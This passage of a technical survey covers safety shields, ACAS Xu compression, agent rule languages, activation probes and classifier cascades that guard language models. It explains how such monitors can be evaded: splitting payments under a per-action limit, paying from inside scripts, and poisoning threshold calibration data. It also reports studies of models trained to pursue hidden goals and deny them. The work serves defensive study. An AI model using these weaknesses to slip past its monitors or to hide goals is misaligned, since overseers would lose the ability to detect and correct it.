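Uppaal Coshy also relies on sampling, so its shield's guarantee is statistical, even though the game it solves is exact. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested the shield. Without it, a learner that only tried to minimise hits never hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 two-minute runs. With the shield, the learner averaged 34.6 hits per run, and the ball never came to rest in 10,000 runs. At 99% confidence, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.053% per run, or one failure in about 63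 hours of play. The shield took 218 seconds to compute.

### Computing only the nearby states

Instead of using a full table, a shield can also examine only the states the system could reach in the next few steps. Its memory use then depends much less on the total number of states, but the computation grows quickly with the number of steps it looks ahead. With 5 actions and 3 possible environment responses to each, there are 15 possible outcomes after one step, about 50,000 sequences after four and 2.6 billion after eight. The number of different states may be much smaller, since many sequences can lead to the same state.

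A shield has more time for its checks when the system makes real decisions only occasionally. A robot in a corridor may have nothing to decide until the next junction, so the shield can check the options there before the robot arrives.

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead guarantees safety only for those steps, unless every path ends in a region already proven safe. On a 20 × 20 grid for the cart and pole, Brorholt and colleagues found that the full calculation deleted every cell. Stopping after three passes left many cells, but a shield based on them would guarantee safety for only three control periods, or 0.06 seconds. They used the three-pass result only to help choose better coordinates, then computed a full shield.

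### The aircraft collision-avoidance table

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses a table to choose between no alert and a weak or strong turn to either side. Each entry scores all five options for a given distance between two aircraft, their directions and speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out by a factor of 180 still left more than 2 GB, which is too large for older certified aircraft computers, where the limit is about 120 MB.

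Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the table's scores. Its top-ranked option differed from the table's in 2% of states, and it took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table. They then replaced it with 45 small networks, only one of which runs for any given state, which made evaluation slightly faster than with the table.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.01451% with the final networks and 0.01472% with the table. If all encounters count equally, that is a difference of about 21 near collisions out of nearly 1,500, which could easily be chance. The networks raised alerts in 65% of encounters, compared with 67% for the table. Compressing the table therefore did not seem to worsen performance, but the researchers warned that simulations could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

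Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for failures in the networks by calculating backwards from collisions. Although they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight, their search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the networks let the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. In one case, the aircraft was already leaving the path of a faster intruder behind it when the networks' advice turned it back.

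Random simulations rarely find such failures. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced 17 failures on average. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, about one simulation in 21 million produced a failure.

Some of these failures may not be due to compression. In one, the intruder is so fast that even a turn at the edge of the system's range comes too late, and the original table might do no better. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These two angles describe the same direction, but Bak and Tran suspect that the jump in value caused the network's error.

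A designer who compresses a table by approximation must verify the result again. Bak and Tran made this possible by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the neural network, which left a finite number of cases to check. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports successful proofs for neural versions of two simplified systems based on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu.

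Exact compression is nearly as small. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) reduced each of five tables from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and checked that every state still leads to the same advice. Their diagrams branch on yes-or-no tests of the state and store any repeated part only once. Part of the reduction comes from storing only the best option instead of all the scores, which they estimate would alone bring a table down to about 94 MB. Without the scores, however, the diagrams can handle only one intruder at a time.

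Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the neural networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states that need no alert, but in only 57% to 70% of those that need a turn. An average over all states hides this weakness because most states need no alert. The tables differ in size from the one Julian and colleagues used, so some of the mismatch may be due to different versions.

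Evaluating a diagram on a desktop computer was also faster, averaging 0.45 microseconds, compared with 1.6 for a network and 123 for a direct table lookup. The table may have been slow because it was too large to fit in the processor's fast memory. The slowest diagram evaluation took 2.6 milliseconds, almost 6,000 times the average. On a chip configured for this one task, the slowest took 2.2 microseconds, which makes it much easier to guarantee that a deadline is met.

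Even a network that copied the ACAS Xu tables exactly would have only the tables' guarantees. The designers of ACAS Xu chose the scores in the tables to keep the expected penalty for collisions and unnecessary alerts low, and did not solve a safety game. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against ten properties that other researchers had proposed for the networks, and four failed in at least one table.

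### Shields that allow a small risk

The shields described at the start of this section block any action that could lead to an unsafe state, however unlikely. On an icy road, where every manoeuvre carries some risk of a skid, they would block every manoeuvre. Probabilistic shields instead allow an action if its estimated risk is low enough.

The usual shield estimates an action's risk of failure, assuming the system acts as safely as possible afterwards, and compares it with the lowest risk available in the same state. For example, if the designer accepts twice the lowest risk and the safest action has a 1% chance of ending in failure, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2%.

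Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk, because the system may take a slightly risky action at every step. If each of 100 steps carries a 1% risk of failure, the risk for the whole run is 63%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that the usual design therefore guarantees no overall level of safety. They call a shield safe if the probability of failure over a whole run stays within a stated limit, whatever the system does. This is a weaker kind of soundness, since the shield may miss some failures, but the designer knows the maximum probability of failure.

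They also prove that no such shield can always avoid unnecessary interference. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right room, and each room has a safe exit and one that always leads to failure. The limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A robot that would take the bad exit in only one of the rooms is within the limit, whichever room it is, but a robot that would take it in both is certain to fail.

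When the robot heads for the bad exit in the left room, the shield cannot observe what the robot would have done in the right one. If the shield blocks the exit, it interferes with a robot that was within the limit. If it allows the exit, it must block the bad exit in the right room, which interferes with a different robot that was within the limit. An ordinary shield avoids this problem because its limit is zero, so it can judge each action without considering what would have happened elsewhere.

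Heck and colleagues describe several ways to deal with this:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the decision-maker would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. It adds up the extra risk taken so far and steps in when the total exceeds the limit. It never interferes with a decision-maker that is within the limit, but it would allow both bad exits, so the robot could fail with certainty.
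- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those situations. It keeps the risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the same actions as an ordinary shield.
- A constructed shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of earlier decisions and adds each one if the worst-case risk of everything it allows remains within the limit.

The constructed shield might add the bad exit in the left room and then refuse the one in the right room. The order of the log therefore matters, because an early, useless risk can use up the allowance for a useful one. The method may also need a large log, since a decision counts as new whenever the events leading up to it differ.

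The shield can keep learning while the system is in use, but only between runs. If it could add a decision during a run, it would let a robot in the left room take the bad exit there, and a robot in the right room take the other. Each addition would look acceptable on its own, but the robot would fail whichever way the coin fell.

A probabilistic shield also needs a more detailed model than an ordinary shield, one that gives the probability of each outcome and not just which outcomes are possible. If the model puts the risk at 0.01% per step, the total risk over a 100-step run is about 1%. If the true figure is 0.05%, the total is almost 5%. The limit also applies to each run separately, so a system with a 1% limit could fail ten times on average in 1,000 runs.

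### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, for instance to run code, send an email or make a payment. It acts one step at a time, so a monitor can check each action before it takes effect. But nobody has a complete model of what an email or a piece of code might lead to, so engineers can't compute a shield by solving a game, though they can write rules instead.

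*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, one or more conditions and a response. For example, before an agent makes a payment, a rule can check whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if so, require the user to confirm it. A rule can also make the agent review what it has done. The paper applies the rules to agents that run code, control robots or drive cars.

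Checking an amount against a limit takes almost no time compared with the seconds a language model may need to choose an action. Responding to a violation can take much longer, because a review by the agent requires at least one more call to the model, and a request for confirmation takes up the user's time and delays the task until the user answers.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If the rules stop 1% of harmless actions and the errors are independent, they interrupt about 39% of harmless 50-action tasks. An interrupted task can continue if the rules only require confirmation, but it fails if they block an action the task requires.

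A rule check can be sound with respect to its rules if every action passes through it and it evaluates those rules correctly. Both requirements are easier to meet for a payment form than for code. An agent allowed to run its own scripts could make a payment from inside one without triggering a rule that covers only the payment tool.

Even an agent that obeys every rule may do harm. If the limit is $1,000 per payment, for example, it can still make ten payments of $900. The designer could limit the total instead, which requires the monitor to remember earlier payments, like the monitors that track whether a program has read a private file. But the designer has to foresee the problem, and the agent may still send a permitted amount to a fraudster.

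Rules applied to one action at a time also lack the lookahead of a safety game. Suppose an agent must honour its contracts and never pay more than $1,000 at once. It signs a contract that requires a single payment of $5,000 next month. Signing breaks neither rule, but the agent can then no longer obey both. A shield computed from the same two rules would block the signing because it leads to a state with no safe way to continue.

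Even a full shield enforces only the rules in its specification. For the Atari game Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield that makes a submarine surface before its oxygen runs out and stops it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The submarine never broke these rules, but the shield did not protect it from the other objects in the water. A test that counted only broken rules would have recorded zero misses, no matter how often the submarine was destroyed.

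## Probes that read a language model's internal activations

Engineers can write an exact rule for a payment limit but not for harmful advice, so monitors for harmful advice learn from labelled examples. Of these monitors, probes need the least compute because they reuse numbers that the language model has already calculated.

### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for that token, called activations. The length of this list is the model's width. The activations depend on the earlier text as well as the token, so the word "shoot" produces different activations in a conversation about films than in one about guns.

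A linear probe multiplies each activation x by a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With activations of 1.5, 0.5 and 2, weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and b = −1, the score z is 3 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 2.5, which gives a probability of about 92%. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations.

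To train the probe, engineers run the language model on texts labelled harmful or harmless and adjust the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels. The language model does not change. The operator then chooses a threshold, usually by fixing the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.

Ball and colleagues' impossibility result concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the model. It doesn't directly apply to probes, because a probe reads the results of the model's own computation. But those results may not contain the answer in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

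### Why a probe is almost free

A probe that reads L layers of width d takes about 2Ld operations per token, because each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates about 377,000 operations for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, assuming 46 layers and a width of 4,096. An external classifier, a separate model that reads the text, takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 billion for a model with 4 billion parameters.

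Their width is too small. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on the same model and gives its width as 5,376. At that width and with 46 layers, the probe takes about 495,000 operations, and the external classifier takes 16,000 times as many instead of 21,000. Even with twice as many layers, the ratio would be about 8,000, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact dimensions.

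| Monitor for a 27-billion-parameter model | Operations per token | Added to the model's own computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 11,000 | 0.00002% |
| Linear probe on 46 layers | 495,000 | 0.0009% |
| External classifier with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 15% |

These figures assume that the model has to process the text anyway and that the probe can read the activations where they are. Moving activations elsewhere can take longer than computing them. When Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes, they found it faster to run the language model again than to store its activations and load them back.

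### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

To stop a harmful answer partway through, an operator needs a probe score at every token. But the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and many harmful answers start out like harmless ones. If half of the exchanges that share a harmless opening later turn harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe's estimated probability of harm for that opening towards 50%. The probe may then raise false alarms on every exchange that starts this way.

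Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic changed the training in two ways. First, they averaged the score z over the last 16 tokens. Suppose harmless tokens score −2 and the alarm sounds above 0. Without averaging, a single odd token that scores 12 would cause a false alarm. Averaged with 15 harmless tokens, the score is (12 − 30)/16 ≈ −1.1, so the alarm stays off. Averaging also delays real alarms slightly. If harmful text scores 3 per token and follows harmless text, the alarm sounds at the seventh harmful token.

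When running the monitor, they replace this average with one that needs less memory. At each token, the monitor takes a weighted average of the new score and the previous average, so it stores one number instead of the last 16 scores.

The second change concerns the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Normally every token counts equally. Here the loss at each token gets a weight proportional to e to the power of its averaged score, so the tokens that look most harmful to the probe count most. Take an exchange with averaged scores of −3, −1 and 3 at three points. The weights are 0.2%, 1.8% and 98%, and the loss changes as follows:

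| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.47 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | 1.14 | 2.99 |

Training now imposes almost no penalty for low scores at the start of a harmful exchange, so the probe can learn that the opening is harmless. It also penalises the one high score in a harmless exchange much more heavily than before. This suits how an operator uses the probe, because one false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

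To test these choices, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and counted an attack as successful if the answer was harmful and the monitor never raised an alarm.

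Each change reduced the number of attacks the probe missed, and the two together worked best. Because the false-alarm rate was fixed, fewer spurious high scores allowed a lower threshold, which caught more attacks. Windows of around 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. Two other loss functions, both based on the highest score so far, did worse.

The probe that read every layer brought the attack success rate down to about 1.4%, and every probe that read fewer layers did worse. Reading another layer adds only about 11,000 operations per token, so a designer has little reason to leave any out. The 1.4% is not quite a miss rate, because some of the attempts may not have produced a harmful answer.

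At the same false-alarm rate on WildChat, the probe beat an external classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and nearly matched a classifier built from Haiku.

### Good rankings and poor recall

Many papers on probes report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful cases when the operator sets the threshold to allow only a few false alarms.

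McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report both measures in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They built probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about medical symptoms. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples, and the researchers dropped ambiguous ones and those that a simple word count could classify. The probes read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

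They compared six ways of turning the activations of many tokens into one score: the mean, the maximum, the last token alone, the highest average over a moving window, and two weighted averages. One weighted average weights tokens by their own scores, and the other, called an attention probe, learns separately which tokens to emphasise. The attention probe did best in development, just ahead of the other weighted average and the plain mean. Using only the last token consistently did badly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

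On data unlike the training examples, the probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. The probe used about a million times less computation than language models with a similar AUROC, which makes it more attractive as a first check before a monitor that needs more computation.

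A probe improves a great deal when it is also trained on a little data from the setting where it will run. Adding just 32 labelled examples raised the AUROC, and with more examples the probe outperformed the best prompted language model. The researchers did not give the language models the same extra training, so the comparison favours the probe.

Handwritten tests exposed some of the shortcuts the probe had learned. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed. It could miss calls for "responsible money laundering", and adding a request for a Barcelona itinerary lowered its score for a request for instructions on harassing people in the street.

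### From short prompts to very long ones

The way a probe combines token scores matters more as the text gets longer. Suppose a probe averages its token scores and flags any text with a mean above 0. A harmful passage of 20 tokens scores 5 per token, and the rest of the text scores −1 per token. In a text of 100 tokens the mean is 0.2, so the probe flags it. In a text of 1,000 tokens the mean is −0.88, and the probe misses the passage.

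Taking the maximum avoids this problem but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000 tokens.

Both problems appear in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained almost all the probes on short prompts only, then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, which they made by adding whole code repositories to short requests.

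| How the monitor reaches its score | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest running average of linear scores | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 different maximum scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
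| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

On short attacks, the designs differ by only a few percentage points. On long prompts, the first two miss nearly every attack, and the next two raise far too many false alarms. The fifth design computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. A short harmful passage can fill a window, while a single odd token has less influence. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, found its design after trying about 2,500 designs.

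The researchers could also solve the problem by training on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive. In a model with a width of 5,376 that stores each activation in two bytes, one layer's activations for a million tokens take up about 11 GB, so a full training set does not fit in the processors' fast memory. The better probe designs avoid this expense, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that running them costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language-model monitor.

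They chose thresholds using an error measure that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. On the test data, the plain attention probe had an error of only 3.5% by this measure, despite missing 88% of long attacks. The chosen ten-token design scored 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.0%, with wide error bars. They set the thresholds on short prompts, which may be one reason false alarms on long ones vary so much.

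The ten-token design also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The study covered only users' messages to the model, not its responses.

### More computation for harder cases

A linear probe adds a separate contribution from each activation, so it cannot capture some patterns that depend on how activations combine. Suppose a text is harmful when two activations have the same sign, as with (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless when their signs differ, as with (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For any choice of weights, the scores of the two harmful points have the same sum as those of the two harmless points, so no threshold can put both harmful points above both harmless ones. The product of the two activations does separate them, because it is 1 for the harmful points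 and −1 for the harmless ones.

Oldfield and colleagues add such products to the probe. Their truncated polynomial classifier adds to a linear probe a term for pairs of activations, one for triples, and so on up to groups of five. At a width of 5,376, a separate weight for every ordered pair would take 29 million weights, and one for every ordered triple would take 155 billion, so they use a compressed form. For each degree k from 2 to 5, the probe computes 64 weighted sums of the activations, raises each to the power k, and adds the results with further weights. The full probe has 1,381,889 weights, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

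Training adds one term at a time and freezes the earlier ones, so the probe still works if it stops early. At run time, the probe evaluates the linear part first and stops if the probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Otherwise, it adds the next term and checks again. If 90% of prompts stop after the linear part and the rest use every term, the probe uses about 143,000 weights per prompt on average, a tenth of the full number. But if the linear part is confidently wrong about a prompt, the probe stops before the later terms can correct the error.

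The tests used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many written to deceive a monitor. Oldfield and colleagues report F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct:

| Model whose activations the probe reads | Linear probe | Full polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 88.1 |
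| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.5 |

The full polynomial gained at most 1.4 points, although its accuracy rose by almost 10 points for some categories, such as requests for private information about individuals. Stopping early often gave about the same F1 as the full polynomial and used only slightly more compute on average than the linear probe.

Changing the data affected the results more than changing the probe did. On Gemma, the linear probe scored 97.8 on prompts held back from the training collection and 88.0 on the separate test set. On ToxicChat, a dataset with different standards for what counts as harmful, it flagged 12.5% of harmless prompts and the polynomial probe flagged 8.0%. The paper gives no recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, so its results are hard to compare with the 43% that McKenzie and colleagues reported.

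### Detecting deception

A monitor that reads only text may be unable to recognise a lie if nothing in the conversation contradicts it. A probe might recognise it if the model's activations differ when it makes a statement that conflicts with what it has learned. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested linear probes for this purpose in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Shire and Kim (2026) report in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues obtained an AUROC above 0.998 on one model. At a threshold that flagged 1% of control responses, the probe caught 96% of the deceptive responses in one dataset.

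Results from late 2026 vary widely. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on language-model agents that work under pressure. Its probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 57% of the cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 19% at a 1% rate.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found an even larger gap on a related task, predicting whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, yet at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 cases. Thresholds meant to allow 10% produced false alarms in 19% to 20% of test cases. Each case was ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm in any attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. False alarms add up over attempts, as they do over an agent's actions, so a threshold set for single attempts is much too low for whole cases.

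Deception also takes several forms, and one probe may not work well for all of them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 71% of the variation in their performance to the wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. The best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but this required knowing the test results.

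In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues from the research organisation FAR.AI instead trained general probes on much broader data. They collected 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They then tested the probes on agents told to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. After each action, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The model has to process these extra tokens, so the check takes more compute than reading existing activations, but far less than a large text monitor.

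The researchers compared the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model tested, with a text monitor built on Kimi K3, another large open model. The text monitor was given the agent's actions but not its reasoning. At a 1% false-alarm rate for both, the probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began. Probe performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data. The simplest probe design is not always enough. On Kimi K3's own activations, a set of linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, while probes that combined information across tokens reached 0.98.

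However, Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the same harmless steps they used to measure false alarms. This guarantees the 1% rate on those steps, but the rate may be higher on new tasks. They warn that false alarms could be a problem in real use, and in one set of long tasks they needed a more specific question to limit false alarms.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. A denial from this model can read exactly like an honest denial from another model, so a monitor that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. The probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. The model did not promote the provider to free customers, and when the system prompt described the user as one, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model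 may have had no hidden goal in that setting. If so, testing a model in one setting could miss a goal that it has in another.

### Access, updates and harmless science

A company that runs its own model can read the activations, but a customer who uses the model over the internet usually can't. *AgentDecept* instead feeds transcripts of Gemini agents into GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and probes that model's activations. The operator then has to run a second language model over all the text, which loses most of the savings from using a probe.

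A probe's weights also fit only the model that produced its training data. A model with a different width has a different number of activations, so the old weights can't be applied. If an update keeps the same width, the mismatch is harder to notice, because the old probe still runs and may still rank cases well.

Shire and Kim set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed across 16 updates to public models. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every such test. Adding the same amount to every score has this effect, because it pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold without changing the ranking. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would raise the rate from 1% to 15%.

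The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 tests in the study's first phase and in 2 of 9 in the second. In one other test it fell by at least half, which can mean more misses. The two phases used different kinds of update and different input formats, so either could explain the difference in results.

Operators can often correct the false-alarm rate without retraining by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This worked in all nine tests in the first phase, but it relies on the stored prompts being harmless. With 1,000 prompts, the new threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who replaces ten of the prompts with very high-scoring harmful ones can raise the threshold to about their scores. After this attack in the experiments, the probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

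A monitor's overall false-alarm rate can be accurate and still understate the rate for some users, such as chemists. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, even though all of them flagged 0.1% of WildChat. If 1% of conversations were about science, a monitor that flagged one in ten of those and nothing else would have an overall rate of only 0.1%.

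## Cheap first checks followed by expensive ones

The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built missed most high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but caught many more at rates of 20% to 40%. An operator can't refuse a third of all harmless requests, but may be able to run a second check on them. In a cascade, a monitor that needs little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a monitor that needs more, which usually makes the final decision.

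### Cost and recall of two stages

Suppose the first stage costs c₁ per case, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share e of all cases. The average cost per case is

cost = c₁ + e·c₂.

The cascade catches a failure only if the first stage escalates it and the second stage then flags it. If the first stage escalates a share r₁ of all failures, and the second flags a share r₂ of the failures it receives, then

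recall = r₁·r₂.

With r₁ = 0.99 and r₂ = 0.95, overall recall is 0.94. Out of 200 failures, the first stage escalates 198, and the second flags 188 of those.

With two stages, a harmless exchange causes a false alarm only if both stages flag it. Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges, of which 200 are harmful, and the first stage flags 5% of the harmless ones. If that stage worked alone, it would interrupt about 50,000 harmless exchanges. If a second stage checks those and flags 1% of them, about 500 false alarms remain, and the second stage has processed about 5% of the traffic.

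The first stage can raise many false alarms, because each one leads only to another check. But it must miss almost nothing, because the second stage never receives the cases it misses. If the first stage's recall r₁ falls to 0.8, the cascade's recall can't exceed 80% even with a perfect second stage, which is a reason to set the first threshold as low as the compute budget allows. The cascade saves computation as long as the escalated fraction e is below 1 − c₁/c₂. If the first stage uses a third as much computation as the second, it can escalate up to two thirds of cases before the saving disappears.

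r₂ depends on how much the two stages' errors overlap. If each stage alone would miss 10% of failures, the cascade misses 10% when they miss the same failures and 20% when they miss entirely different ones. Less overlap reduces false alarms, however, because the cascade flags a harmless case only if both stages flag it.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a cascade sometimes performed slightly better than running its second stage on every case. They suggest that a first stage with a low threshold removed many of the second stage's false alarms and few of its correct ones. Putting a probe in front of a classifier as large as the guarded model cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. These results come from a fixed set of test cases, and the researchers warn that attackers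 may find the weaker first stage easier to defeat, in which case the attack never reaches the stronger monitor.

### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the guarded model may help with. The 2025 system had one external classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the computation and caused another 0.38% of traffic to be refused.

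In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, all meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- The last-generation system is their own implementation of the 2025 design.
- The exchange classifier is a single classifier, built on Claude Haiku 3.5, that reads each answer together with the prompt.
- The two-stage cascade puts a small classifier in front of a newer exchange classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5.
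- The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe and combines the scores of both stages.

Paid outside testers looked for high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and each of those answers had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
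|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The exchange classifier halved both refusals and the vulnerability rate, but increased compute by half because a larger model had to read the answers too. The two-stage cascade kept those gains with less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute. The production system used an eighth of the cascade's compute, and testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours. No tester got it to give all eight answers at the required level of detail.

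The vulnerability rates are based on very few discoveries, and the tests differed. The four systems guarded three different models, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards before testing the two cascades. The table is good evidence that the production system uses much less compute than the others. It shows no obvious sign that the production system is weaker, but it provides little evidence that a probe makes the system more robust.

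### Why the same design has two refusal rates

The 2025 system refused 0.38% of traffic and the last-generation system in the table only 0.073%, although they share a design. Cunningham and colleagues do not explain the gap, but they set the thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of the WildChat conversations. A higher threshold gives fewer refusals with no change in design, so this choice probably accounts for much of the difference. The traffic also differed. Each figure in the table comes from the first week after that system went into service, except the production system's, which comes from a month-long shadow deployment in which it scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the results.

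The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is 32% when measured from 0.073%. The cheapest system also refused more queries than the two-stage cascade, at 500 per million compared with 360.

The refusal rates also include correct refusals. They are upper limits on the share of traffic that was harmless and refused.

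### Checking the reported savings

The first stage of the two-stage cascade costs about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second. With c₂ = 1, the formula gives

cost = 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433.

The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the cascade's compute, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Tightening the first threshold would therefore save little. Even if nothing went on to the second stage, the cascade would still use a third as much compute as running the second stage on everything.

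A probe removes this floor because it uses almost no compute itself. In the production system it escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the total compute is about 0.055 on the same scale. The earlier figure of 0.433 is 7.9 times as large, which closely matches the ratio of 27.8 to 3.5 in the table.

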